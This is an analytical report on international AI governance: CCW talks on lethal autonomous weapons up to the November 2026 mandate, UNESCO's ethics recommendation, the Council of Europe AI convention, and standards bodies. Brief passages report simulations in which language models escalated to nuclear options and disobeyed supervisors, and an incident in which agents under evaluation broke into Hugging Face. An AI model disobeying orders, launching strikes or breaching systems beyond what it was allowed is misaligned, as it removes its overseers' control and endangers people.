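States easily agreed to the first step, an informal meeting, because it could not bind them. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts. Russia thought a formal group was premature but did not block the decision. The group began work in November 2017, and within a year Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, Australia and South Korea were among the states that rejected the proposal.

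In 2019 all the parties endorsed eleven principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are non-binding and general enough that a government with an autonomous weapons programme can endorse them without changing that programme.

At the 2021 review conference, many more states wanted negotiations, but Russia, India and the United States refused. The United States offered a non-binding code of conduct. Treaty supporters did get a hint of a treaty into the mandate, which required the group to take into account "the example of existing protocols". Two years later, they got "elements of an instrument" into a new mandate, which left the instrument's legal nature open. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and states asked the group to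 finish before the end of 2025 if it could, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The group finished in September 2026, shortly before the mandate expired.

The nouns in the table are a better guide to progress than the verbs. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution telling a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty in 2024. A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to binding law if its object is a convention, and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far kept that object out of the mandate.

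### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, told Le Poidevin (2026) in March that progress was urgently needed. The aim at that point was a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years and worked from a draft that he first put forward in 2024. He told the preparatory meeting that the final set of elements, which the group adopted by consensus, includes:

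- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, meaning a description of what the text is about
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgment
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, which depend on people being able to understand its anticipated effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

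In den Bosch called this a "monumental result". The characterisation was probably the hardest part, and the US delegate said it had "long eluded us".

Delegations had to give up a great deal for consensus, some of it very late. Brazil complained that the final text left out references to the weapons' reliability and predictability and to the traceability of their use, which had been in every earlier version. The group had also weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria said a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report, reports more specifically that the US and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours making amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike.

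A week later, delegations disagreed about what they had adopted. Supporters of a treaty usually want a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The French delegate said the report confirmed this approach, while Cuba's delegate regretted that the text did not reflect it. Both countries had joined the consensus, which suggests that a text can lose precision as delegations negotiate toward agreement.

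France also listed what was missing, including rules on legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical standards for testing. The United States had a similar list and wanted the group to spend more time on modified systems and on how existing law applies. France was open to addressing these gaps through negotiation, while the United States wanted further expert work first and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting days.

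### The proposal to negotiate and the fight over observers

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol in 2027. Løvold reported that their expert group would have met for 25 days in three sessions and delivered a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. That is nearly as many days in one year as the previous group had in three years, which was 30. The seven states did not propose any particular bans. Negotiations would have started from the September elements, so a state that had accepted those elements could not easily claim that the content was new to it.

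When the conference opened on 16 November, there was some doubt that it would discuss the proposal. The previous week, two annual meetings on existing protocols, one on mines and the other on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting an agenda. Russia had refused to consent without new limits on observers, the organisations and states that attend without being parties. Its main concern was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which in recent years had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

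According to Løvold, Russia's terms allowed observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this a "prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany argued that it would give one delegation powers that belong to the conference president. The United States also objected, although campaigners sometimes treat it and Russia as a bloc.

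On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda on the same grounds, and the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, halted the meeting before noon. (One of the two Anews reports on the result wrongly calls him Thorneycroft.) He was still looking for a solution six hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia's delegate assured Thöni of Russia's "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It may also have wanted to use up time, or simply to silence the EU, and the same objection could serve all three purposes without Russia having to say which it had in mind.

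Much of the rest of the week took place behind closed doors. Stop Killer Robots complained that observers could not attend many of the discussions, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several countries that had not joined the convention, according to Antena 3. States never carried out the formal review of the convention and its protocols. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) describes a cycle of about five years, so the next regular chance may not come until 2031.

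### How the wording changed

Most of the discussion in Geneva was about a slower version of the treaty proposal, which called for a protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported this version early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, followed the text through the last two days.

| When | What the text would have the experts do |
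|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
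| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" to a framework convention would be, and it did not last long.

Supporters of a treaty had lost their main point by two in the morning, before the argument over "negotiate" ended. The text no longer committed anyone to a binding result, so Russia had little to fear from the word. Løvold reports corridor talk that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the final concession may have had more to do with what a diplomat could sign at that hour than with the substance. Russia's reported objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is stranger, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on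 Prohibitions or Restrictions".

It is hard to tell how isolated Russia was. According to Yeni Şafak, Thöni told reporters that "some delegations" had objected to the verb, which suggests that Russia was not the only one. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately stalled and acted in bad faith, whereas the Americans had looked for a text that everybody could accept. But the United States did not want a commitment to a treaty either. Because Russia was refusing everything, the United States could be helpful about wording with little risk of ending up with such a commitment.

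The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the experts are to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement that law, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form. A binding protocol would therefore need at least three more consensus agreements: on the text, on the recommendation that it be binding, and on its adoption by the parties. States can block the protocol at any of these stages.

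In October, Løvold had expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures, a veto each and no firm deadline. They got the veto but did not rule out a binding text, although nothing now commits states to one. The 2028 end date is fairly firm by the standards of these talks. The United States had suggested five years, according to RBC-Ukraine. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

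Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. She told reporters that the path to a treaty was "still open". António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but he leaves office with only a plan to keep working on one. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought states had put the problem off for another two years, the Los Angeles Times reported.

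Nakamitsu is right that the mandate permits a treaty, but the previous mandate did too. The strongest evidence for her view is that the experts now have a whole instrument to write and a deadline for saying what it should be. But a treaty in 2028 would need the agreement of the states that refused in November to aim for one, and nobody has explained why they would agree.

### Whether existing law is enough

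Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. Russia accepts that humans should control them, but wants each state to decide how. It considers the convention the best place to discuss these issues and believes that taking them to another forum would be counterproductive, and it says the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions".

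The United States takes a less absolute position. It wants more work on how existing rules apply and what states should do to follow them, and it wants governments to voluntarily share information about their practice. In doing so, it concedes part of the other side's case, because if experts still need years to work out how the law applies to these weapons, a commander using one today cannot be sure either.

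The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the same law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain. These judgments are difficult for a person who activates an autonomous weapon, because that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

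Both sides accept the existing law but disagree about who should settle its unclear parts. Under a treaty, states would settle them together and be bound by the result, while the Russian approach would leave them to each government, including those now fighting with these weapons. That approach puts a lot of trust in the armed forces that most need the rules, and the Red Cross has the stronger argument, at least for unpredictable weapons.

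Singapore made a more practical objection. Its delegate agreed that many would see a binding instrument as the gold standard but warned against a "premature" one, which he explained as a treaty that the states with significant capabilities do not join. Unlike concerns about not understanding the technology, this one would not be resolved by more study. If Russia refuses to join because it wants freedom of action, another two years of expert meetings will presumably not change that.

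Singapore also wanted further legal, operational and technical work, a more ordinary reason for considering negotiations premature. India likewise asked for "sufficient time" to continue deliberating, for rules that would not impede legitimate research, and for an end to talk that stigmatises new technologies. Mexico replied to such arguments that the group had already identified what needs regulating. Panama said that if states only renewed the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days a year at most, since it doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost.

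Verification is a harder problem for a treaty, and delegations said less about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy in 1987. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector cannot easily tell whether a drone's software requires human approval, and the owner can change the software after the inspection.

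This is a good reason to expect less from a treaty than its supporters sometimes promise, but a weaker reason to have no treaty, because states banned blinding lasers without setting up inspections. A ban can still affect what armies buy and train for, and what their lawyers will approve.

### Counting the states in favour

Reports of how many governments wanted a treaty range from 66 to 130. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 in August, including only parties to the convention. Løvold counts 130 countries that have ever signalled support for a treaty, which is more than the convention has members. During the conference itself, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and The Guardian reported over 100.

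The Guardian's list of positions, as relayed by Antena 3, is confusing. It puts European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran among those that support a new protocol or are open to one, but it also puts Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, South Korea and Japan among those arguing for a non-binding agreement. Statements at the September meeting clarify this a little. France said the next mandate could be one to negotiate "a future instrument", and Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument". Neither committed itself to a binding one, so a journalist could fairly list such a government as open to a protocol or as favouring a non-binding agreement.

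The October resolution has the same ambiguity. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it with 163 votes in favour, 5 against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and 9 abstentions. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told reporters that China had kept up a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The resolution calls for negotiating an instrument, but only about 100 states asked for a treaty in Geneva a month later. Perhaps a third of the states that voted for the resolution were therefore not ready to go that far, or did not say so.

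In 2023 the same committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. That text mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. By 2026 the committee was calling for negotiations, with a net loss of only one supporting vote, so most governments had come to accept a much stronger request. But the United States, the most important military power, had voted for the 2023 text and was now against.

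The two meetings also allow an unusually clean comparison of the two voting rules, because they dealt with nearly the same question a few weeks apart. In New York, five objections did not change the result. All the objectors except North Korea are parties to the convention, and any one of those four could have stopped the mandate in Geneva. But the New York result does not oblige anyone to negotiate. The ICRC has urged governments to find a way to act on the resolution, and before the conference Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible place to start.

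This is awkward even for states that want a treaty. In September, South Africa called for a negotiating mandate. In the same statement, it warned against moving the talks outside the convention because that could deepen the divisions, a warning Russia could agree with.

### Military AI that neither forum covers

Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe command systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose the steps of an attack to soldiers. They also describe a US programme to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, in which AI sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The programme's priorities include integrating the command and control of nuclear weapons.

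Neither UN process covers most of this. The Dialogue is civilian, and the CCW's experts deal only with weapons that attack without human intervention. If an officer approves a target that software recommends, the weapon is outside the usual definition, even if the officer had only a few seconds to look. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, and that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes. At such a pace, approving a machine's choice can become little different from letting it through. The check on AI-identified targets that the experts dropped in September would have dealt with part of this problem.

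Nuclear command is outside the CCW because the convention covers only conventional weapons. The evidence that AI would be dangerous there comes partly from simulations. In one that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the role of a country's leaders and let them choose actions ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes, while another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations with models that companies have since replaced, and no government is known to have given a language model control of its missiles. But the results are a reason to examine how commanders would use advice from such models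 in a crisis, and neither the CCW's experts nor the Dialogue can do that.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for formal arms control on military AI because governments are still working out what they want from it. They point instead to confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces. The US proposal for voluntary exchanges on autonomous weapons is one such measure.

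The General Assembly has begun separate discussions on military AI more broadly. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses of military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. In 2025 the Assembly also addressed AI in nuclear command and control in a separate resolution, which the United States and Russia voted against. None of these resolutions gives anyone a mandate to write rules, so discussions of military AI are about where those on autonomous weapons were in 2014.

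## UNESCO and the Council of Europe: an expert study, then an agreed text

Experts have studied autonomous weapons since 2014, and states have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty on them. UNESCO and the Council of Europe each took less than four years to get from a study of AI to an agreed text. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Both studies supported making rules, and it is questionable whether either could have reached a different conclusion.

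### UNESCO's preliminary-study rule

Under UNESCO's rules of procedure, a proposal for a new international text must come with a preliminary study of its technical and legal aspects. The Executive Board, made up of 58 member states, examines the study. The General Conference, where all the members meet every two years, then decides whether there should be a text and whether it should be a convention (a treaty) or a non-binding recommendation. Members must put a recommendation before their national authorities within a year and report later on what they did about it.

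This prior-study requirement is fairly easy to meet. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) cites UNESCO's study by its full title, which gives its subject as "the technical and legal aspects relating to the desirability of a standard-setting instrument". The experts therefore had to show that an international text on AI ethics was desirable and explain how it would fit with existing law, but they did not have to predict how the technology would develop or show that a text would change behaviour.

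Once the study is done, UNESCO's General Conference votes. It can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority and a convention by a two-thirds majority, so a single objector has far less power there than in the talks on autonomous weapons. For a proposal with enough support to pass, the study is the main obstacle.

### From the study to the recommendation

In August 2018 UNESCO asked COMEST, its advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, for the preliminary study, according to a UNESCO text that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020) reproduced. COMEST had finished the study by early March 2019 and recommended a new instrument.

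UNESCO had already planned its next step when it announced the result. *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), a press release carried by UP' Magazine, reported that the Executive Board would receive the study in April. It described this as the start of a dialogue with member states aimed at moving towards a new instrument. The Board had not yet discussed the study or agreed with it.

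UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that in November 2019 the General Conference decided it was "timely and relevant" to prepare an instrument in the form of a recommendation. The decision settled the question of timing and ruled out a treaty before drafting began. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have argued for years over both timing and whether to have a treaty. Governments that might have fought a binding instrument had much less reason to fight over the wording of UNESCO's recommendation.

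A new expert group then wrote a first draft, which UNESCO (2020) issued that September. Government representatives went through it in two sessions, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. They had ten working days, a third of the time given to the experts on autonomous weapons for their set of elements.

The preamble shows some of what governments changed. The expert draft said that dealing with risks "should not hamper innovation". UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the version that states approved in June, says "innovation and development" instead. States also added "fundamental freedoms" to a mention of human rights, and replaced "new and responsible practices" of research with research that is "ethically-conducted". Each change gives some group of governments a phrase to cite later, but none does much to change the substance of the sentence.

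The Director-General sent the text to the General Conference as UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the Conference adopted it that November. The United States had no say in the decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

### Whether the study could have stopped UNESCO

In theory, an unfavorable study could have ended the process in the spring of 2019. If COMEST had reported that existing law was adequate, or that nobody yet knew enough to write useful principles, the Executive Board would have had a good reason to stop. Any government that disliked the idea could have quoted the report at every later stage.

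In practice this was unlikely. COMEST is UNESCO's own commission, and UNESCO was already interested in the subject when it asked for the study. A commission on the ethics of technology will rarely conclude that a new technology needs no ethical guidance. The question was also easy to answer with a yes, because it is hard to call a non-binding text on ethics undesirable when governments, companies and campaigners are already writing their own.

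The study played a modest but real role. It presented governments with a tentative plan and the reasons for it, and gave them some months to object. The UN's newer AI panel lacks even this connection to rule-making, because no decision to make rules depends on its reports.

The content also changed after COMEST's work. According to the Council of Europe's study, COMEST wrote of "AI-based machines" and "cognitive computing". By September 2020 the new experts had replaced these terms with a broad definition of systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. The change was substantive because a definition determines what a text covers.

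### The Council of Europe's feasibility study

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) on 11 September 2019. Under its terms of reference, quoted in an overview by the Council of Europe (2020), CAHAI had to "complete the feasibility study and produce the potential elements" of a legal framework for AI. The same committee therefore had to assess whether a framework was feasible and start to outline it.

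The committee met online in July 2020. Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported that the committee would decide by the end of the year whether a treaty should go ahead, although the headline implied that work on one had already begun. All 47 countries that were then members of the Council of Europe, including Russia, sent representatives. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Israel and the Vatican attended as observers.

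CAHAI adopted its study at a meeting held from 15 to 17 December. More than 200 members, participants and observers took part, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). Because government delegates discussed the study in detail before adopting it, it was partly the first round of the negotiation rather than a fully independent expert study. A footnote records, for example, that "a few CAHAI members" wanted a clearer definition of AI than the others did.

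The committee's argument for new rules began from existing law. It found "no legal vacuum", since human rights and data protection law already apply to AI, but it identified several gaps:

- Existing rights are worded so broadly that judges may disagree about what they mean for AI. The right to a fair trial, for instance, might or might not include a right to examine evidence that an AI system produced.
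- No law clearly guarantees human oversight, technical robustness or transparency when AI makes important decisions about people.
- Courts can hear a person whose rights an AI system has violated, but they have few ways to deal with harm to elections or democratic institutions, where no single person is the victim.

The second gap makes the others worse. A person who cannot find out how a system reached a decision cannot show that the system discriminated, so the right not to suffer discrimination protects that person less, even though the law has not changed.

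The committee also explained that a system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if governments or companies apply it to millions. At an error rate of 0.1%, a system that assesses 5 million benefit claims gets 5,000 of them wrong.

Two other findings pointed away from a detailed treaty. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who reviewed 116 documents on AI ethics for the committee, found that the documents agreed on general principles but often disagreed sharply about what to do. Nearly everybody wanted transparency, for example, but it was unclear whether this meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. When the committee asked governments about their own laws, thirty member states had strategies but only four reported legal frameworks for specific AI systems, so there was little national law for a treaty to harmonise.

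### "Premature" and the choice of a framework

The committee compared several ways to fill the gaps. States could add a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, but that would suit general rights better than specific duties, and the court that enforces it already had too many cases. They could update older treaties on data protection or cybercrime, but each covers only part of the subject. They could adopt another non-binding text, which would be quick but depend on goodwill, or they could write a new treaty.

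On the last option, the study says that "it may be considered premature" to draft a convention with detailed legal obligations on AI, because states might refuse to join a rigid treaty, or might join it in large numbers and so hold back research, including research that could save lives. Singapore's objection to an early treaty on autonomous weapons was close to the first reason. The second is the more familiar fear that lawmakers will act before they understand the subject.

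The committee's answer was a less detailed treaty, a framework convention, which commits states to broad principles and leaves them a good deal of freedom over how to apply them. States can add protocols with more specific rules later. The committee recognized that every protocol would need its own ratifications and that the whole arrangement could become complicated. But it kept the option of binding law open by asking the Committee of Ministers for a mandate to develop the elements of a legal framework, which "could include a binding legal instrument".

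This is the most useful thing either study did. In the talks on autonomous weapons, participants have mostly used "premature" as a reason to keep talking. The Council of Europe's committee treated prematurity as a drafting problem with a known solution, which the organisation had already used for national minorities and, in effect, for biomedicine.

### What the convention leaves out

A successor committee negotiated the treaty from 2022. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes two years of work by the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States. Russia, which did most to block a mandate on autonomous weapons, had no seat in these talks because the Council had expelled it in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No single member could have vetoed the result, since the Committee of Ministers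 needs only a two-thirds majority to adopt a treaty.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius. The parties accept duties on matters such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and remedies for people whom AI systems harm. They must also identify and manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. Article 3 limits where these duties apply.

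| Activity | How the convention treats it |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | The duties apply in full |
| Other private companies | Each party must address the risks, but may choose to do so by other measures |
| National security | Parties need not apply the convention, but must still respect international law |
| National defence | Outside the convention |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

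No one had to propose the defence exclusion, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already puts national defence outside the organisation's work. The statute dates from 1949, 70 years before the AI committee was set up. A government that wanted the treaty to cover military AI would first have had to seek a change to the statute.

The other exclusions are harder to trace to particular governments because the treaty text doesn't show who proposed them. The research clause follows from the 2020 study, in which the committee had warned against curtailing research. Several governments probably wanted the national security exclusion. The EU's AI law, the AI Act, also exempts systems used only for national security, so European negotiators had no obvious reason to insist that the treaty go further.

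The clause on companies matters most, since companies build nearly all the leading systems. The committee wrote in 2020 that a legal structure obliging companies to comply "may be appropriate", especially where their interests differ from the public's. The convention obliges governments to do something about companies but lets them decide what. This looks like a compromise between the EU, which was about to have a law that binds AI companies, and governments without one, most obviously the United States. The US hosts many of the leading developers, and covering them fully would probably have required an act of Congress. This is an inference from what each side had to gain and does not prove that Washington asked for the clause.

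Governments' declarations show how much latitude this choice gives them. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose the looser option and promised "other appropriate measures", without listing any. All three declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

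### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed signatures by 20 states and the EU but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even further ratifications in November could not have brought it into force by early December.

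The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states, which make up more than half of the Council's membership, has signed separately. So the three ratifications will most likely have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, among them the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

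The 2020 study had warned that governments might vote for a treaty, or even sign it, without ratifying it. The framework approach was meant to make joining easy. It has worked for signatures, which have risen by four since September 2025, but hardly at all for ratifications.

But it is too early to call this a failure. The Council's cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold, opened for signature in November 2001 and took about 31 months to enter into force, in July 2004. Its data protection convention took more than four and a half years. By early December 2026, the AI convention had been open for 27 months. By the study's count, 64 states had joined the cybercrime convention by 2020, so a slow start is weak evidence of how many states will eventually join a treaty. However, AI is changing faster than computer crime did in 2001, and a treaty that binds nobody until 2028 would apply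 to very different systems from those its drafters had in mind.

### What each organisation gave up

| | UNESCO | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Study ordered | August 2018 | September 2019 |
| Study finished | March 2019 | December 2020 |
| Text adopted | November 2021 | May 2024 |
| Time from study to text | 32 months | 41 months |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Binding on parties once in force |

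The treaty took only nine months longer than the recommendation, even though governments usually fight much harder over binding text. The Council of Europe had fewer members than UNESCO, they already shared a human rights treaty and a court, and the framework form kept the most contentious details out of the negotiations.

UNESCO's members agreed at the start that their text would not be legally binding, and in return they got blunter language. The recommendation they adopted says that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring (rating people's general behaviour or trustworthiness) or mass surveillance, and that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI. China, often criticised for surveilling its own population, was among the members that adopted it.

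The Council of Europe's members are generally more willing to accept limits on surveillance, but their treaty contains no such ban. Each party must assess whether certain uses require a moratorium, a ban or some other measure. A party can make the assessment, decide that no ban is necessary and still comply with the treaty.

UNESCO's text is more strongly worded than the Council of Europe's convention, but only the convention is legally binding, so neither wording nor legal force alone is enough to rank them. A campaigner in a country with a surveillance programme can quote UNESCO's sentence to the government that accepted it, but cannot enforce it in court. Parties to the convention will have to provide remedies and report to the other parties on what they have done, but their duties are vague enough that a weak effort may pass.

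### Whether the studies changed the result

A good deal of evidence suggests that the Council of Europe had largely made up its mind before the study was finished. The study says in its third paragraph that a legal response "should be developed", long before the analysis of gaps meant to support that claim. Its conclusion describes the legal framework as something that CAHAI "has been entrusted to develop", although CAHAI's formal task was to examine whether a framework was feasible. In October 2020, two months before the study came out, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a binding instrument. The study also did not include doing nothing among its options, the mildest of which was to help states share good practice.

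But the form of the response was still open. A non-binding recommendation, a protocol or a set of updates to older treaties would each have satisfied the mandate. The committee gave reasons against relying on any of these alone, and governments mostly followed its advice. It recommended a binding text that was not "overly prescriptive", a risk-based approach, room for bans and a follow-up mechanism, and versions of all four are in the convention. The convention's treatment of companies is vaguer than the study's language had suggested.

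The study probably justified a decision to act and helped shape what the action would be. Its match with the agreed text may be weak evidence of this, because a committee of government delegates was bound to predict what governments would accept, and the study may itself have been a negotiation. But the work behind it also brought in facts that did not come from the delegates, such as the finding that ethics documents share principles but differ on practice, a situation that suits a framework convention.

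The case that the study influenced the outcome is weaker at UNESCO. The study mainly recommended having an instrument, which UNESCO was already leaning towards, and a different group of experts wrote the text and changed the definition. The preliminary-study rule mainly set the order of events and required UNESCO to give reasons, rather than testing a doubtful proposal.

Neither case shows what a prior-study requirement does when powerful members are determined to stop a project. The voting rules gave no government a veto in either case. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the experts also agreed on a report, but it did not settle the matter. A study can help states choose a text when they broadly want one, but it does little to change the position of a state that doesn't.

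### The most capable AI systems

Neither text has rules written for the most capable AI systems. UNESCO adopted its recommendation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council of Europe finished its study almost two years before. The 2020 study mostly discusses systems that score, sort, watch or recommend, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, recognise faces or choose what people see online. Concern about these systems was justified, but the study's evidence came from harms that had already occurred, as evidence in studies usually does. A text built on such evidence tends to cover those harms best.

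The convention's negotiators were still at work for 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They kept CAHAI's recommended approach and wrote the treaty without reference to any particular technology, so it covers the newest models. The duty to manage risks could apply to a system that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its operator's control, since either might threaten the right to life. Where appropriate, governments should also require tests before a system's first use. But the convention sets no threshold for especially capable models, and it does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for or what test results would require a developer to hold a system back.

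The research exclusion could matter more for these systems than for older ones, because some of the danger now comes before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. If a similar incident involved an unreleased system in a country bound by the convention, the developer could argue that the work was research and therefore outside the treaty. The government could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing that may interfere with human rights, and a breach that exposed people's private data would probably count as such interference. It is less clear whether the treaty's duties would apply before any breach, when the test's designers believed they had safely contained it.

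The study had offered a better tool for such cases. It recommended considering a precautionary approach, which could include prohibitions, where an AI system poses a significant risk and it is uncertain whether the harm can be reversed. The convention lets each party decide whether to take this approach. UNESCO's recommendation asks for impact assessments, human oversight and the prevention of unwanted harm, but it gives governments no means of checking whether a company has met these requests.

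Membership also limits both texts, because neither has the full support of both China and the United States, the two countries that dominate AI computing. China accepted UNESCO's recommendation but has not signed the convention. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when it adopted the recommendation, and it signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it.

For now, the convention's most concrete connection to advanced models is through the EU's AI Act, which the EU has named as its way of applying the convention to companies. The act sets specific duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. However, the EU adopted those duties before it signed the convention, and they would bind the same companies without it.

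## Standards bodies: how ITU and ISO/IEC admit new AI work

Technical standards bodies write much of the detail on how to test an AI system, which UNESCO's recommendation and the Council of Europe's convention leave out. A standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something. Companies can usually ignore one until a law or a contract refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators must presume that a company meets certain legal duties if it follows a standard that the European Commission has cited for those duties. World trade rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A little-known standards committee can therefore decide what counts as an adequate test.

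Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in two settings. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for digital technologies and has 194 member states. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI, known as SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. At ITU, the main dispute is whether a subject falls within the organisation's remit. In SC 42, a proposal can fail because too few members are willing to do the work.

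### ITU's remit and its resolution on AI

Article 1 of ITU's constitution defines the organisation's scope, which was originally international telecommunications. Since a conference in 1998, ITU has also worked on information and communication technologies (ICTs) more broadly, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). Member states still disagree about how far ITU should go into matters such as internet governance. The Internet Society wants ITU's AI studies to stay within ITU's "technical remit" and avoid duplicating work elsewhere. The Internet Society has a stake in this because it supports the engineers who write the internet's core protocols in a separate body, and a more ambitious ITU could displace that body.

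ITU's highest decision-making body is its plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years. The 2022 conference, in Bucharest, adopted Resolution 214 on "artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies". As the second half of that title reflects, ITU may work on AI where it relates to networks and ICTs, but it has no general mandate over AI.

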